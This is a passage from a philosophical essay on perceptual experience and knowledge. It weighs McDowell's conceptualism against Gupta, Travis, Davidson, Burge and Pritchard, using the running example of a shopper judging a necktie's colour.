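McDowell also has a more ambitious reply to Brandom. He argues, as he did against Davidson, that beliefs could not be about the world if the world merely caused them. Brandom thinks that a person's beliefs do answer to the world if she and others can criticise them in the light of everything else they accept. The shopper's abilities do not settle this disagreement, because they show that she has experience but not that thought would be impossible without it.

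### Gupta's conditional entitlements

Anil Gupta, another Pittsburgh philosopher, gives experience an essential role but denies that experience by itself can entitle anyone to a belief. He calls his position reformed empiricism. His *Experience and its rational significance I* (2019) is part of a debate with McDowell, Bill Brewer and Susanna Siegel. Gupta notes that all four agree that perceptual judgements are often rational and even knowledgeable, and that experience contributes to this. They differ over what experience is and how it contributes. McDowell contributed a set of comments and *Responses to Brewer, Gupta, and Siegel* (2019).

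What divides Gupta from McDowell is clearest in an argument that Gupta examines in *Empiricism and Experience* (2006). Applied to the shopper, it runs:

1. If two experiences are subjectively identical, they give the person the same thing.
2. Experience never gives anyone anything false.
3. What experience gives is a proposition, something that can be true or false.
4. So the experience of a green tie in daylight does not give the shopper the proposition that the tie is green, since she could have a subjectively identical experience in front of a blue one.

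Anyone who accepts these premises will conclude that people learn from experience only how things appear, which leads back to the highest common factor view. McDowell rejects the first premise because he thinks the fact is available to the shopper only in the good case. Gupta accepts the first two premises and rejects the third.

Gupta replaces the proposition with what he calls the hypothetical given. A person brings a view to each experience, which includes her beliefs, her conception of herself and the world, and her ways of connecting experiences with judgements. The experience makes it rational to move from that view to certain judgements. In *Discussion of Anil Gupta's “Outline of an Account of Experience”*, Byrne, Goldhaber and colleagues observe that this rational transition is fundamental to Gupta's picture. One can think of an experience as a function from views to judgements. If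 the shopper thinks that the light is ordinary, her experience makes it rational for her to judge that the tie is green. If she thinks that the lamps make blue things look green, the same experience makes it rational to judge that it is blue.

Thomas Kuhn described a real case of this from the history of science. Seventeenth-century electricians saw bits of chaff rebound or drop from electrified bodies, where a modern observer would report electrostatic repulsion. Gupta can say that each judgement is reasonable given the observer's view, without having to decide which one the experience by itself supports.

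The view must also be reasonable. A man who has decided, for no reason, that neckties are snakes in disguise is not entitled to conclude that there is a snake on the counter. But if each experience yields only conditional entitlements, it is hard to see how experience could make a view reasonable. Gupta's answer appeals to convergence among people who start from different views and go through the same course of experience. They will have to revise their views as problems arise. If every acceptable starting point eventually leads to the judgement that the tie is green, the entitlement to that judgement no longer depends on where anyone started.

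Some starting points never lead there. Someone who thinks that all their experience is a dream can fit any experience into that view without changing it. Gupta excludes such views because of how experience affects them, without assuming that they are false. McDowell and other critics regard these restrictions as substantive. If they are right, Gupta has relied on an assumption about which views deserve to be taken seriously that did not come from experience.

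Gupta requires less background for perceptual belief than Wright does. Vuletić and Beck describe a debate in which Wright and Annalisa Coliva hold that perceptual beliefs depend on very general propositions, such as that one's senses are mostly reliable. Gupta denies this, arguing that the shopper could defend her belief under questioning without mentioning such a proposition, and that a sceptic can doubt such a proposition at least as easily as he can doubt that the tie is green. McDowell should sympathise with the second point, which resembles his own reply about Descartes's demon.

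Gupta and McDowell both think that what the shopper learns by looking depends on what she already believes or knows, but they disagree about how. Gupta thinks this background and her experience must combine to produce an entitlement. For McDowell, the background puts her in a position to see that the tie is green, and seeing this is a complete warrant. They therefore disagree about two shoppers who both think the light is ordinary, one in daylight and the other under lamps she has no reason to suspect. By Gupta's first premise, their experiences make equivalent contributions, so their judgements are equally rational. McDowell agrees that neither shopper deserves criticism but thinks the one in daylight has the better ground.

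Gupta can allow that only the shopper in daylight knows the tie's colour, but he cannot say that her experience gave her a better reason. McDowell would therefore presumably classify Gupta's account with the hybrid view. It improves considerably on earlier versions, because it explains how the same experience can reasonably lead people to different conclusions and how it can force them to change their minds. But the first premise still needs support, since McDowell's objection to the argument from illusion applies to it too.

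Gupta also rejects conceptualism. On his account, experience presents people with things in the world, including things they may be unable to think about, and those things manifest appearances. Kranti Saran, in the 2024 volume, objects that these appearances threaten to form a veil between the perceiver and the world. McDowell has a different concern. If the shopper's experience does not present the tie as being any particular way, something must explain why her view and her experience together favour "green" over "blue". Gupta explains this by appeal to the connotations of words, his term for people's tendencies to apply words when certain appearances prompt them. McDowell would want to know how being prompted to say "green" gives the shopper any better reason to say it than the chicken-sexer has to say "male".

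## Travis's objection and the 2008 revision: conceptual content that is not propositional

Gupta denies that the shopper's experience presents the tie as being one way rather than another. The American philosopher Charles Travis had already argued for this on other grounds, and his criticism helped persuade McDowell to revise his account of experience in 2008. In *The Silence of the Senses*, Travis (2004) attacks the view that an experience has a face value, meaning a way it represents things as being, which the person may accept or reject. He thinks people represent things as so only to themselves, when they judge, and that perception only puts their surroundings in view. In *Are the Senses Silent?*, Wilson (2018) quotes Travis's remark that things "are just presented to us, full stop".

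Travis accepts that a tree's rings represent its age and that states of the visual system carry information about light, so he does not dispute vision science. He rejects a richer kind of representation, which Wilson describes by four conditions. What the experience represents must be either so or not so. It must give the experience a face value. The person must receive it, unlike her judgements, which she makes herself. She must also be able to recognise what is represented simply by having the experience, even if she cannot report it. Travis counts Peacocke as well as McDowell among his opponents, because nonconceptual content is also supposed to meet these conditions.

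### Too many ways to look

The last condition does most of the work. If the shopper can recognise what her experience represents, the obvious way for her to do so is by how the tie looks. Matthews (2019), in *Recognition and Judgment*, summarises Travis's reply as a dilemma between two notions of looks, the visual and the thinkable. Applied to the tie, the argument is roughly this:

1. If the shopper's experience represents the tie as being a certain way, she can recognise which way from how it looks.
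2. In the visual sense, how the tie looks depends on what it resembles, and it resembles too many things for its look to single out one way for it to be.
3. In the thinkable sense, how things look is what the evidence suggests, and seeing what the evidence suggests already involves judging.
4. So her experience does not represent the tie as being any particular way.

In daylight the tie looks like a green tie, but it also looks the way a blue tie does under the shop's lamps, and the way a good paper imitation would. It cannot be all of these things, and nothing in its look favours one over the others. Someone who finds an empty hook where the tie used to hang might say that it looks as if somebody has bought the tie. Her statement has a definite content, but she has reached it by thinking about the hook.

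A defender of content might suggest that the experience represents a disjunction, such as that there is a green tie, or a blue one under odd lamps, or a paper one. Wilson points out that the whole disjunction would then be the experience's face value, so Travis's argument would apply to it too. The suggestion would not help McDowell anyway, since such a disjunction gives the shopper no reason to believe that the tie is green.

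A better objection is that the second step confuses how things look in themselves with how they look to someone. The tie and its paper imitation share their visible properties, so a list of those properties fits both equally well. But to the shopper, the tie could still look more like a tie than like folded paper.

McDowell objects to the first step. Early in his paper, Travis remarks that it would be "cheating" to let "it looks as if the tie is green" simply mean that the experience represents the tie as green. Such looks would have a content, but nobody could recognise the content from them. McDowell discussed this passage in a 2013 lecture in Dublin. According to *On McDowell's response to Travis' 'The silence of the senses'* (2017), he rejected the demand that people be able to read the content of an experience off the way things look. This fits the account of "looks" that he took from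 Sellars, on which the tie's looking green to the shopper already involves a content, so she has no separate look to consult. Similarly, people don't usually discover what they believe by inspecting their beliefs for a mark that reveals their content.

McDowell's answer seems right, but if looks don't settle the content of the shopper's experience, he must explain what makes it about the colour green rather than the look that green ties share with blue ones under lamps. Wilson thinks this challenge remains unresolved for many theories of perceptual content. McDowell could say that the shopper has learned to recognise colours, that her experience draws on this capacity, and that it therefore presents green even when the lamps mislead her.

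Travis also has an objection that doesn't depend on looks but on a distinction between the historical and the conceptual, which Wilson (2014) discusses in *Perception*, in a review of Travis's collected essays. The tie on the counter, with the colour it has this afternoon, is historical. Being green is conceptual, because any number of other things could be green, including things nobody has made yet. Travis thinks that the shopper can see the tie but can only think that it falls under a generality. If so, McDowell made a category mistake when he said that people take in facts. Matthews replies on McDowell's behalf that the shopper sees only the tie, and that recognising it as green doesn't require her to see a generality as well.

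### Davidson's reply

Davidson had criticised McDowell from the opposite direction in his *Reply to John McDowell* (1999). He argued that if McDowell means by "experience" something with propositional content, then to have an experience is to take something to be so, which is to believe it. Such a belief would be special only in that the world causes it by acting on the senses. Davidson's own account already included such beliefs, so he could not see what McDowell thought it lacked.

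Propositional content is not enough for belief, since hopes and suppositions have it too. But when the shopper looks at the tie, it strikes her as actually being green, which makes her experience much more like a belief than like a hope. McDowell had earlier answered with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which the lines look unequal even to someone who knows they are equal. Davidson's defenders can reply that someone who has measured the lines is still inclined to believe that they are unequal, but resists the inclination. McDowell came to take the objection seriously, and conceded that anyone who gives experiences propositional content will find it "hard to deny that experiencing is taking things to be so".

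Travis and Davidson agree that wherever there is propositional content, somebody is judging or believing something. Travis infers that experience has no content, and Davidson infers that any experience with content is a belief. McDowell tries to avoid both conclusions by arguing that experience has content that isn't propositional.

### Content that nobody has put together

In *Avoiding the Myth of the Given* (2008), McDowell withdraws two assumptions. The first was that experience could draw on conceptual capacities only if it had propositional content. The second was that the content of an experience must include everything the experience enables a person to know without inference. Gersel and colleagues note that these assumptions are independent. Someone could hold, for example, that an experience has the propositional content that there is a red bird on the fence, and still deny that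 this content includes everything the person can tell about the bird by looking.

To replace the first assumption, McDowell borrows Kant's term "intuition" for a state in which an object is in view, present to someone through some of its features. The shopper has in view a tie, along with its colour, shape and place on the counter, but she has not yet made any claim about it. McDowell calls the content of such a state intuitional, and the content of a judgement or assertion discursive.

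The content of a statement and the content of an experience are unified in different ways. When the shopper says that the tie is green, she combines the meanings of her words, and she could have combined them differently or talked only about the shape. In her experience, the colour, shape and position already belong to a single thing without her having to unite them. Kant claimed that the same function gives unity to a judgement and to an intuition. McDowell takes this to mean that a person's understanding is responsible for both, although she doesn't direct it in experience.

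To say something about what she sees, the shopper has to separate a feature, such as the colour, from everything else in view and connect it with a word. McDowell calls this carving out. People never do it with most of what they see. The shopper could invent a name for the exact shade of the tie, but probably won't. McDowell still counts the shade as part of the conceptual content of her experience, because it is already in a form in which it could become the content of a word or a thought. He therefore no longer needs to say that she has a demonstrative concept for every shade she can distinguish.

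With the revision, McDowell can answer Davidson clearly. Having a tie in view entitles the shopper to take it to be green, but is not itself a case of taking anything to be so. McDowell also concedes a good deal to Travis, since the experience no longer has a face value for her to accept or reject. He still holds, however, that the tie is present to her as green, and Travis would ask how this differs from representing it as green. The difference must be that when all goes well, the colour itself is in view. McDowell thinks the connection with knowledge remains obvious, because an experience that presents someone with a red, rectangular object in front of her enables her to know that there is something red and rectangular there.

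### The cardinal

McDowell replaces the second assumption using the example of a birdwatcher who sees a cardinal, a red North American songbird, and immediately knows what it is. Her companion has equally good eyesight and an equally good view, but has never heard of cardinals. McDowell thinks the bird might be visually present to both in exactly the same way. His earlier view ruled this out. It implied that if the birdwatcher knows without inference that the bird is a cardinal, her experience involves the concept of a cardinal. Her companion's experience can't involve that concept, because the companion doesn't have it.

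On the new view, the experience contains the bird's visible features but not its being a cardinal. McDowell suggests that the content is naturally limited to what Aristotle's tradition called the proper and common sensibles. The proper sensibles of sight are colours, which people can perceive only by seeing. The common sensibles, such as shape, size, position and movement, are available to more than one sense. Even the concept of a bird need not be part of the content. McDowell is more tempted to include "animal", though as a description of how the features belong together, an idea he takes from the philosopher Michael Thompson, and not as a further feature. For example, the parts of an animal perching on a fence belong together in a way that the parts of a tie on a counter do not.

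An intuition can therefore make knowledge available in two ways. The birdwatcher may draw out something already in the intuition, as when she judges that the bird is red, and then the experience by itself entitles her to the judgement. Or she may use an ability her companion lacks to recognise the bird, and judge that it is a cardinal. McDowell says that the experience then plays only a part in entitling her to the judgement.

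McDowell insists that the birdwatcher has not inferred anything in either case, because she doesn't need premises that she could know independently of knowing that the bird is a cardinal. She also differs from the chicken-sexer, who has nothing relevant in view. But as Gersel and colleagues mention, McDowell has treated the physicist's report of a mu-meson as inferential, however quickly she makes it. This distinction is sensible, because the birdwatcher can see the thing she identifies, whereas the physicist sees only a trail that it left.

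### Does Travis fall into the Myth?

McDowell agrees with Travis that experience brings things into view without making claims about them. But he thinks that Travis, by removing concepts from experience, has fallen into the Myth of the Given. McDowell now describes the Myth as the idea that something could be given to a person to know without drawing on the capacities that knowing it requires. The shopper's knowledge is that of a rational being, who can ask whether she has good reason for her beliefs. McDowell infers that her rational capacities must already be at work when the tie comes into view, since otherwise the tie would not be available to her reason.

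Travis thinks that the shopper uses the concept of green when she recognises what she is looking at, and he doesn't claim that anyone can know that a tie is green without that concept. All the capacities that her knowledge requires are in use by the time she knows anything. For the charge to succeed, McDowell has to show that these capacities must be in use earlier, in the seeing itself.

The cardinal example makes this harder to show. McDowell has allowed that the concept of a cardinal need play no part in how the bird is in view, and that the birdwatcher can still know without inference that it is a cardinal. Travis can ask why the shopper's knowledge of the colour should be different.

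### What the cardinal does to the case for concepts

Gersel and colleagues turn this question into an argument against the revision. On their reading, the case for conceptualism in *Mind and World* depends on a person's ability to compare the content of her experience with the content of her judgement. The case works only if all non-inferential perceptual knowledge allows this comparison.

The birdwatcher can't know that a bird is a cardinal just by having a red bird in view, because many red birds are not cardinals. Suppose her experience presents an animal of exactly this shape and colour, and cardinals are the only such animals in North America. Then what she sees there is certainly a cardinal. But she doesn't see which birds live in North America. If she had to rely on the fact that only cardinals there look like this, that fact would be a premise, and her knowledge would be inferential.

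Gersel and colleagues do not blame the move from propositional to intuitional content for this problem. Strictly speaking, only propositions can entail one another, so a tie in view cannot entail that it is green. But the shopper can still compare what she sees with what she judges in a looser sense. She can recognise that the tie in view is just as she judges it to be, and the presence of its colour guarantees that her judgement is true.

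The birdwatcher's experience may also guarantee that the bird is a cardinal, but this does not explain how she can tell that it is one. McDowell holds that an experience of a particular bird could not occur without that bird. This bird is a cardinal, and presumably could not have been anything else, so having the experience ensures that the bird is a cardinal whether or not the person having it has the concept. The same is true for the birdwatcher's companion, who has no idea what the bird is. The birdwatcher must therefore have some way of appreciating that her judgement is in order other than through the content she shares with her companion.

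Gersel and colleagues suggest that their Authority Model supplies it. The birdwatcher knows that she can tell a cardinal when she sees one, and she knows when to withhold judgment. This knowledge is part of having the ability, whereas the chicken-sexer would have her knack even if she had never learned that she was reliable.

This is a good account of the birdwatcher, and Gersel and colleagues extend it to the shopper. The green must be visible to her, but if a bird can be visible to someone who then recognises it as a cardinal, a colour could be visible to someone who then recognises it as green, without the concept of green having shaped how the colour was present. McDowell writes that some concepts can stay out of the content of experience, "but not all can", and Gersel and colleagues end by saying that it isn't obvious why.

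McDowell can't simply accuse them of the Myth of the Given, because they don't suppose that sensing alone justifies anything. On their proposal, the shopper uses her conceptual capacities in response to the visible colour, and she couldn't know the colour without them. He can point to a difference between recognising a colour and recognising a kind of bird. If asked how she knows that the bird is a cardinal, the birdwatcher can mention its crest and red feathers, but if asked how she knows that the feathers are red, she can only look again. Recognising a kind of bird does seem to depend on having something more basic in view. But people could need to see some features in order to recognise others without needing concepts to see the basic ones.

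### Is it still conceptual?

That further claim depends on what makes intuitional content conceptual. Browning (2019), in *McDowell and the Contents of Intuition*, argues that McDowell uses the notion of intuitional content in two senses, one in which it can't account for how distinct people's perceptual awareness is and another in which it isn't fully conceptual. The tie example shows how this difficulty could arise. If the shopper's experience contains only what she already has concepts for, it contains "green" but not the precise shade she distinctly sees. If it contains that shade, which she has never singled out in thought, it is unclear what makes this part of the content conceptual.

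McDowell would answer that the shade is already in a form that the shopper could use in a thought. But Kalpokas (2019), in *Two Versions of the Conceptual Content of Experience*, cites Tim Crane's observation that many who believe in nonconceptual content would happily accept this answer. They also think that she can attend to the shade, form a concept of it and name it. They say that she thereby conceptualises something that wasn't conceptual before, while McDowell says that she carves out something that was already conceptual. It is hard to think of any fact about the shopper that would settle which description is correct.

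McDowell uses Kant's claim that the same understanding unites judgements and intuitions to argue that an intuition is conceptual before anyone carves anything out of it. But Kalpokas observes that for Kant the capacity that unifies a judgement is a capacity to predicate one thing of another. If that capacity also unifies intuitions, we would expect them to be propositional too. McDowell relaxes the connection by denying that every form of judgement must have a counterpart among intuitions. This makes his position consistent, but the less alike the two kinds of unity are, the less reason there is to think that a single capacity produces both.

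### The case for going back

Kalpokas concludes that McDowell should have kept his earlier view, partly because an object in view doesn't seem to be the right sort of thing to justify a belief. Suppose the shopper explains her belief by saying that she sees this green tie. Her reason may be the fact that she sees it, but then she has to know or believe that she sees it, and that belief, rather than the experience, justifies her belief about the tie. If instead she sees the fact that the tie is green, the experience itself supplies what she judges. She can also reason from it directly, as someone who sees that a neighbour's car is outside can infer that the neighbour is at home. McDowell has said that he doesn't think reasons must be propositional, but Kalpokas complains that he has given no hint of how they could be anything else.

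People sometimes offer objects as reasons. If a colleague doubted that the tie was green, the shopper might just hold it up, and that would normally be enough. Kalpokas could say that this is enough only because the colleague then sees that the tie is green. McDowell would say that the colleague sees the tie, with its colour in plain view, and judges accordingly. Ordinary practice fits both descriptions, so Kalpokas has identified something McDowell needs to explain but hasn't shown that McDowell can't explain it.

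Kalpokas also doubts that the cardinal looks the same to the birdwatcher and her companion. The duck-rabbit drawing can look like a duck and then like a rabbit. Following Wittgenstein, Kalpokas imagines someone who is blind to such changes but has the same inclinations to judge as everybody else. This person must lack something in the experience itself. A spoken sentence likewise sounds different to a listener who knows the language, and McDowell can't explain this by listing sensible features that every listener hears. Kalpokas asks why the birdwatcher should feel inclined to say "cardinal" at all, unless the bird looks like a cardinal to her.

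These examples make it likely that expertise often changes how things look or sound. McDowell can accept that, because he said only that the two people's experiences *might* be just alike, and a single such case would refute his old assumption. Expertise could also change what stands out, so that the birdwatcher notices the crest first and her companion notices the colour, even if neither person's experience includes the concept of a cardinal.

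Matthews thinks that McDowell conceded too much to Travis. On Matthews's account, for a rational being to perceive something is to recognise it as something, and recognition is different from judgement. For example, someone whose neighbour puts decoy birds around the gardens may seem to recognise a cardinal on the fence and still decline to believe that one is there. This is an effective reply to Travis, who treats all recognition as judgement.

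Matthews goes on to argue, from Kant, that nobody could perceive anything without recognition of this sort. To be aware of a bird for more than an instant, a person has to take it to be the same thing that was there a moment ago, which means bringing the successive moments under a concept. Even if that is right, the concept could be very general. The birdwatcher's companion can follow the cardinal from branch to branch under the concept "animal", or just "that thing". So the argument gives some support to McDowell's belief that experience must involve some concepts, but much less to Matthews's view that concepts such as "cardinal" belong in it.

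### Basic concepts and revision

A Kantian critic raised a different problem in 2024. If two people can see a cardinal alike however much or little they know about birds, then the concepts at work in their experience seem to provide a common basis for everything else that people learn by looking. Yet Sellars held that empirical thinking is rational because it can correct itself and put any claim in jeopardy, "though not all at once". McDowell accepts that people must be willing to revise their concepts as well as their beliefs. He then seems to face a dilemma:

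- If the basic concepts are empirical, people might have reason to revise them, and what everyone most basically sees should be able to change as a result.
- If they are purely formal, like Kant's concept of an object in general, they are safe from revision, but they are too abstract to present anyone with a red bird.

What people most basically see seems to stay the same whatever they discover. Children who call a dolphin a fish learn to call it a mammal, but it still looks like a fish. The critic infers that the most basic sorting of things by their appearance is not conceptual, and that people take rational responsibility for it only when they test it.

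The dolphin doesn't prove this, because the Müller-Lyer illusion persists in the same way, and McDowell has always held that an experience can be conceptual and still resist correction, since it is not a judgement. Nothing in the cardinal example requires all people at all times to share the same basic concepts, either. The objection is more troubling when a concept changes. Suppose people became convinced that colours depend partly on the observer. Their concept of green would be different, but ties would presumably look the same as before. If the experience is the same before and after, McDowell has to say which concept of green it involves.

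### Learning to see

Nagase's proposal avoids some of these difficulties by calling a capacity conceptual if people can use their understanding to improve it. The main example from perception is an expert radiologist, who can spot a lesion in an X-ray in less than 200 milliseconds. That is too little time for a deliberate eye movement, so the radiologist is hardly reasoning. But she acquired the ability partly through reasoning. She knows that fluid in the lungs blocks X-rays that air would let through, and that the blocked areas stay white on the plate. She used this knowledge to train herself to notice certain white patches and ignore others. X-ray technologists, who don't learn this way, don't become as good at spotting lesions.

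According to Nagase, the training changes the radiologist's perception as well as her interpretation of it, because different features now stand out for her. The same could be true of the birdwatcher, who may have studied field guides and learned which birds to expect in which woods. Her ability would then be conceptual because of how she acquired and maintains it, whether or not "cardinal" is part of the content of any experience. Nagase doesn't deny that experience has content, but on this view Travis's question about which content it has is less urgent.

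Nagase's proposal does not fit McDowell's division very well. In 2008 McDowell counted colours as part of the conceptual content of experience and left cardinals out. By Nagase's test, recognising cardinals is the clearer example of a conceptual capacity, because people study to do it. Painters and dyers may train their eye for shades, but hardly anyone learns to see green by thinking about it. Nagase also credits bees with concepts of a kind, since they combine cues from the sun and from gravity to find their way home, whereas McDowell means capacities of beings who can reflect on their reasons. Nagase shows that understanding can shape perception, which is a substantial part of what McDowell wants. Gersel and colleagues could accept this and still ask why the concept of green must be involved whenever the shopper sees the colour of the tie.

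Capacities also raise the problem of error again. People can usually get better at recognising something because they sometimes get it wrong, and even a good birdwatcher will occasionally mistake a decoy for a cardinal, as the shopper mistakes a blue tie for a green one. McDowell nevertheless holds that when either of them gets it right, she has a warrant that she could not have if her belief were false.

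## How a fallible capacity can give an indefeasible warrant

McDowell also thinks that a knower must be able to say what her warrant is. If asked how she knows the tie's colour, the shopper should at least be able to reply that she can see it. Tyler Burge thinks this asks too much of ordinary perceivers. His *Perceptual Entitlement* (2003) defends an account on which perception can warrant a belief even if the believer has no idea how. McDowell replied in *Perception as a Capacity for Knowledge* (2011), a lecture at Marquette University that gives his fullest explanation of how a capacity that sometimes fails can give a warrant that rules out error.

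### Burge's charge

Burge calls a warrant an entitlement if one can have it without the concepts needed to grasp it, even on reflection. He thinks perception gives entitlements to toddlers, dogs and adults alike. The shopper, unlike a dog, can cite her experience, but he thinks it gives her the same sort of warrant as the dog's. In *Entitlement* (2020), Burge blames the opposite view partly on philosophers' long preoccupation with impressive kinds of knowledge, such as mathematics, which he calls "knowledge deluxe", and partly on their wish to answer sceptics. He thinks people can know what they see without having refuted sceptics.

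Burge wants a single account that covers animals, children and adults. McDowell replies that knowledge may be a genus with several species, and that he is describing only one of them. That species belongs to beings who can ask, as Kant did, "What can I know?" Someone who asks this about herself must be able to recognise the credentials of anything she counts as an answer. McDowell can therefore allow that dogs and toddlers know things. This answers the complaint, described in a review of Burge's *Cognition through Understanding*, that on such theories young children and animals know nothing.

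Burge raises another objection that applies even to adults. Suppose a man says his neighbour is at home because her car is in the driveway, and a friend suggests that she may have taken the bus. The man has to see why this matters, and perhaps he should stop claiming to know. If the shopper's experience is a defeasible warrant, like the car's presence in the driveway, then she seems to need an answer to the suggestion that the lamps may be odd. She would have to argue that although her warrant could be defeated, nothing defeats it today. To argue this, she would need the concepts of a defeasible warrant, a defeating condition, and a reason for discounting such a condition. Many sensible adults know what colour their ties are without ever having thought in these terms.

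Burge later protested that he hadn't meant people would have to use these ideas explicitly. In *Tyler Burge on disjunctivism (II)*, McDowell (2013) concedes that he should have put the objection differently, since Burge had written only of a "know-how" mastery of the concepts. But he thinks his reply still works, because people would need such mastery, in either form, only if perceptual warrant were defeasible. If the shopper's warrant is that she sees the tie's green colour, there is no possibility of error for her to argue away. She need only be able to say something like "I can tell a green thing when I see one", which takes little sophistication.

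This reply is effective, but the shopper must still understand the difference between seeing that something is green and its merely looking green, and she should become more cautious when the light is strange. People can do both without a theory of warrant. Burge repeated the charge of hyper-intellectualism in 2011, so he was not persuaded. The remaining question is whether McDowell may treat her warrant as indefeasible.

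### From fallibility to defeasibility

McDowell thinks that Burge and many others take perceptual warrant to be defeasible because of an argument like this:

1. The shopper's capacity to tell colours by looking is fallible.
2. So whatever state she gets into by using it, she could be in that state when the tie was not green.
3. So any warrant that such a state gives her is defeasible.

McDowell accepts the first step. A capacity is fallible, he says, if someone can exercise it without doing what it is a capacity to do. This definition doesn't restrict what the capacity can be for. McDowell describes the capacity to tell whether things are green as a capacity to get into positions in which their greenness is visibly there for one. The shopper gets into such a position in daylight, but under the lamps she only thinks she has. The second step wrongly attributes a feature of the capacity, that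 its exercises can fail, to every exercise, including those that succeed.

The description of the capacity is not neutral, even though the definition is. Burge could describe it as a capacity to form perceptual states that are usually accurate. That description makes the second step seem much more plausible, since the shopper might form the same state in front of a blue tie. Black similarly observes, in a review of *Perception as a Capacity for Knowledge*, that the inference works, if at all, only for those who already assume that perception is not the sort of capacity McDowell takes it to be. McDowell is therefore entitled to say that fallibility does not decide between the two descriptions, but he needs some other reason to prefer his own.

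Near the end of the lecture, McDowell suggests that nobody would accept that a belief could be knowledge when its warrant left open that it was false, unless they thought there was no other way to have perceptual knowledge. Burge has a reasonable answer. Suppose someone knows that nine-tenths of the balls in an urn are red. She has a warrant for believing that the first ball drawn will be red, but Burge agrees that she may not know it, even if she turns out to be right. He thinks perception is different. A true perceptual belief based directly on what the person perceives is knowledge, barring special complications, even though its warrant did not guarantee its truth. So Burge agrees with McDowell that some warrants are not good enough for knowledge, but disagrees about which ones.

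The example of the man with the car in his neighbour's driveway also makes McDowell's suggestion less plausible, because people often say they know such things and seldom mean that they have ruled out the bus. McDowell's better argument is still the one about the two spectators at the football matches, that whatever separates knowledge from ignorance should be available to the knower, though Burge does not accept that requirement.

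### Eighty putts

McDowell holds that a fallible capacity can provide conclusive warrants. He compares denying this to concluding that golfers can't sink eight-foot putts because even the best miss some. In an earlier version, he made the same point about basketball players and free throws.

Suppose a player sinks 80 putts out of 100. Those 80 balls are fully in the hole, even though she sometimes misses, and it would be absurd to say that she sank four-fifths of a putt 100 times. Her success rate is useful to someone betting on her next putt, but it has no bearing on whether a ball that has already dropped is in. Likewise, if the shopper looks at 100 green-looking ties and the lamps mislead her about five of them, McDowell can say that she saw the colours of the other 95, rather than that she got 100 glimpses that each fell a little short of showing her a colour.

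Burge objects that a perceptual event that succeeds could have failed. When a golfer sinks a putt, her stroke could have missed, for instance if the wind had risen, but the *sinking* of the putt could not have been a miss. The shopper could have been in her perceptual state and been wrong if that state is like the stroke, but not if it is like the sinking. Burge's main reason for comparing it to the stroke comes from the science of vision. McDowell thinks that her warrant, at least, is like the sinking, and *McDowell’s infallibilism and the nature of knowledge* (2020) defends him on this point. An experience in the good case has one property that it shares with a matching illusion and another that the illusion lacks, and McDowell holds that the experience justifies a belief because of the second. Burge can accept everything McDowell says about golf and still ask why the shopper's warrant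 should come from the property that is missing in the bad case.

The analogy has a more serious weakness, which is that a putt counts whether or not the player knows it went in. Suppose she putts in thick fog, and the ball makes no sound whether it drops or rolls past. A caddie who walks to the hole will find 80 balls in it, but the player can say of any particular putt only that it probably went in. None of her 80 successes entitles her to say that she succeeded. McDowell cannot allow the shopper's successes to be like that, because he thinks a warrant has to be available to the person who has it.

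Better aim would not help the player. Longworth (2018), in *Kern on Knowledge and Fallible Capacity*, makes a similar point about an argument by Andrea Kern, whose *Sources of Knowledge* defends a view close to McDowell's. Kern imagines a person who could not possibly have an inaccurate perceptual experience, and says that her experiences would justify her beliefs without needing any justification themselves. Longworth doubts that infallibility would make this difference. If she could not tell by reflection that her experiences were accurate, and did not know that she was infallible, it is hard to see why she would be better placed than anyone else. She would be like a golfer who sinks all 100 putts in the fog. So the difference between a success and a warrant does not depend mainly on how often people fail, and an analogy about failure rates cannot explain how the shopper's success becomes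 available to her.

### Knowing that one sees

McDowell explains this by appeal to self-consciousness, as he did with the zebra. On his view, someone who can learn things by perceiving can use the same capacity to know that she learned them that way. In the lecture he calls it "a single capacity, self-consciously possessed and exercised". The golfer in the fog has to walk to the hole to learn whether she has succeeded, but the shopper who has the tie's colour in view is already in a position to know that she sees it.

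McDowell considers the obvious objection. Since the capacity is fallible, the shopper may be unable to tell a bad exercise of it from a good one, however careful she is. So it seems that even in daylight she cannot know that this exercise is a good one. For all she knows, she is under the lamps, so she does not know that the tie is green.

McDowell replies that this objection repeats the original mistake, since a capacity that sometimes fails to give self-knowledge may still succeed at other times. He quotes the German philosopher Sebastian Rödl, who points out that someone who is fooled does not know that he is fooled, but it does not follow that someone who is not fooled also fails to know that he is not.

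Longworth asks what would make it follow. One possible answer is that telling apart is symmetrical, so if people in the bad case cannot tell that they are not in the good case, people in the good case cannot tell that they are not in the bad one. Longworth thinks this principle is false, because a very drunk man may be unable to tell that he isn't sober, but when he is sober he can tell that he isn't very drunk.

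The example refutes the general principle, though it is not quite like the tie shop. Drink damages the man's judgement, whereas the shopper under the lamps can still think clearly. A sober man can also notice that he walks straight and speaks clearly, while the shopper in daylight has no such sign apart from the colour of the tie itself. McDowell could reply that the lamps interfere with her capacity to see colours as drink interferes with the man's capacity to judge his own condition. In both cases, the conditions that cause the error also keep the person from noticing it.

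The other possibility is that reflection can always detect an experience's essential features. Then a hallucination that its subject could not tell from seeing would have to be the same kind of experience as seeing. Longworth thinks the dispute depends on this principle and does not claim to have disproved it. McDowell has to reject it, so he must accept that a person could not discover some important facts about her own experience by reflection. That is a surprising concession for an internalist, but the undiscoverable facts all concern cases where the capacity fails. He can still say that when the shopper does see the colour, she can know that she does.

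This defence is consistent and again blocks the argument from fallibility. But like McDowell's reply to Wright, it gives the shopper's self-knowledge no foundation beyond the seeing.

### Telling the cases apart

The shopper has looked at 100 ties and said of each that she can see that it is green. She was right 95 times, but she cannot now pick out the five mistakes. So she can't sort her good cases from her bad ones, and sorting is the usual test of whether someone can tell two kinds of thing apart. Yet on McDowell's account, she could know on each of those 95 occasions that she was in a good case.

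The British philosopher Duncan Pritchard calls this the distinguishability problem. He has developed McDowell's ideas into a position called epistemological disjunctivism, on which a perceiver in the best cases has a reason that guarantees the truth of her belief and can know by reflection alone that she has it. The problem for such a view is this:

1. In daylight, the shopper can know by reflection that she sees that the tie is green.
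2. She also knows that nobody can see what isn't so.
3. So she can work out that she is not in the bad case.
4. So she can tell the good case from the bad case.
5. But she cannot tell them apart.

Pritchard, in *Epistemological Disjunctivism* (2012), denies that the fourth step follows from the third. He distinguishes having evidence that favours one hypothesis over another from being able to discriminate between the situations they describe. The zoo visitor cannot discriminate between a zebra and a cleverly painted mule by looking. But she may know that zoos have little to gain from painting mules and would probably be found out. This favours the hypothesis that the animal is a zebra, so she may still know that it isn't a painted mule. In the same way, the shopper's reason in daylight favours the hypothesis that she is in the good case, although she cannot discriminate between the cases.

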